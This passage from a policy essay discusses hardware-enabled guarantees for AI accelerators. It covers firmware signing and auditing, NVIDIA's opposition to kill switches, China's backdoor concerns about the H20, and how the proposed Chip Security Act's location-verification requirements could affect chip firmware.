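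Even if NVIDIA kept sole control of the signing key, auditors could use attestation to check that an accelerator was running the same firmware NVIDIA had given them. If they also had the source code and could compile it into an identical file, they could examine what the firmware does. They would have to repeat this for every release.

Proving that NVIDIA had not secretly signed another version would be much harder. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is easy to show that a signature exists, but proving that none exists would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device holding the private key. For example, a signing module could count its signatures, and auditors could compare the count with the releases they had reviewed. If the module had signed 41 files and the auditors had seen only 40, they would know that one was missing. But the count would not include signatures made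 with a copy of the key outside the module.

The flexHEG proposals have more safeguards for the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They would also consider using several processors from different manufacturers and comparing their outputs, although one compromised processor might then be able to disrupt the accelerator.

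*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* develops this idea for rival blocs. Each bloc would make its own version of the processor, and the device could lock down if the two processors' outputs differed. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude. The extra hardware might raise the overhead from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, and the blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted.

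The same work recommends that rivals design parts together and justify every choice, because a deliberate weakness can be hard to spot in a finished design. It mentions long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted such a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers.

None of this protects the accelerator's firmware. A bloc could ask to supply a second root of trust that must also approve it, much as some H100 boards already have an external security chip. This second root would have to be inside the accelerator's package or a secure enclosure, since an owner could otherwise rework the board to bypass it.

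### NVIDIA's objection to built-in controls

NVIDIA opposes controls of this general kind. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on the company's blog, Reber argues that a control the owner cannot remove is itself a vulnerability, and he calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". NVIDIA's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars as well as data centres. Reber argues that if someone can disable the chips remotely, hackers and hostile states will try to gain the same power, and a single flaw could affect all of these systems.

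Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept access to each chip's key so that it could read messages when legally authorized. Researchers found flaws in the system, and the government's access undermined confidence in it. The government had announced Clipper openly, which shows that disclosing a control does not make it safe.

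The objection is serious for an encrypted-only rule. Whoever certifies the guarantee processors could shut down a data centre by revoking their certificates. A bug in the pairing code could have the same effect. Under the flexHEG proposal for compulsory updates, parties could also eventually stop the accelerators by refusing to approve any update. The guarantee processor also holds the session keys, so a compromised one could read its owner's data.

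Supporters of an encrypted-only rule usually reply that manufacturers already control the firmware. An H100 owner cannot install firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, and NVIDIA could already sign an update that disabled the chip. Owners can't remove secure boot either, and they accept it because it keeps attackers out. On this view, the rule would be a new use of a power manufacturers already have, and sharing the key among several parties would make that power safer than it is now.

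This reply is only partly convincing. Owners can decline NVIDIA's updates today and keep using their accelerators. Requiring a current licence or an approved peer creates a new risk, because the accelerator then depends on someone else's continued cooperation. The reply is stronger against Reber's claim that there is no "good" secret backdoor, because the rule could be public and buyers could agree to it before purchase.

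Clipper is also an imperfect comparison, because it was designed to let the government read private messages, whereas the encrypted-only rule restricts which devices an accelerator may work with. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze demonstrated one of Clipper's best-known flaws. Users could forge the data that gave the government access, and so keep the encryption while escaping the control. The encrypted-only rule might similarly fail against the people it is meant to restrain while still burdening everyone else.

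The rule could apply only to data-centre chips, which would leave hospital scanners and cars unaffected. This answers part of Reber's argument, but it does not help a hospital or an air-traffic service that rents computing from a data centre.

### Chinese suspicion of NVIDIA's chips

Officials in China, a buyer of these chips, have raised the same fear. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by US experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA denied there was one, and Reber's post followed within days.

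The regulator's suspicion matters even if it was unfounded or partly a bargaining tactic. If NVIDIA were the only signer under an encrypted-only rule, China would have to trust a US company, subject to US orders, not to exempt American accelerators or shut down Chinese ones. Opening the guarantee processor to Chinese inspectors would not remove either worry.

Beijing also objects to US chip controls on economic grounds. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes an embassy spokesperson who accused the United States of politicizing trade and technology. The accusation was a response to plans to add three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the US defence bill.

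### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, has come close to passing. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to include it in the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this year's, so the Act was not law and its wording could still change.

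*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered to the House in June, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre AI chips. The term covers any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". On its own, that definition could include a firmware rule that accepts only encrypted links.

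But the required mechanism has the narrower purpose of verifying whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo. The examples are on-site audits, regular confirmation by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal can travel only so fast, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. None of this restricts which devices the chip may connect to or requires encrypted links.

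The June text also addresses the kill-switch objection. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that policymakers might use the Act to require kill switches, and pointed to RAND's ideas for offline licensing and fixed sets of chips. Huizenga's amendment states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch, or that meaningfully weaken its cybersecurity. The clause limits only what the law directs the department to do, and does not expressly forbid the department from requiring such mechanisms anyway. An encrypted-only rule would probably count as hindering functionality, because it stops a working chip from operating over unencrypted links.

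NVIDIA seems to resist tracking less than it resists kill switches. Newsroom America summarizes a November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* report that NVIDIA had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the Act's tracking requirements were technically feasible. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed computers with NVIDIA chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

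The Act could still affect firmware. Huizenga's version does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so the checks would probably run in software or firmware. A location check in firmware would rely on the same signing key as an encrypted-only rule, and installing a signed release without the check would disable it.

The Act could lead to stronger mechanisms later. Two years after it becomes law, the Commerce Department would have to report on possible improvements, including ways to prevent tampering and unauthorized use, and on the cost of defeating them at scale. It could then require some of them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that this whole process might take about four years, roughly as long as an accelerator stays useful for frontier work. The requirements would also not apply to chips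 in the United States, so American data centres could still use plaintext links even if a later rule required encryption.
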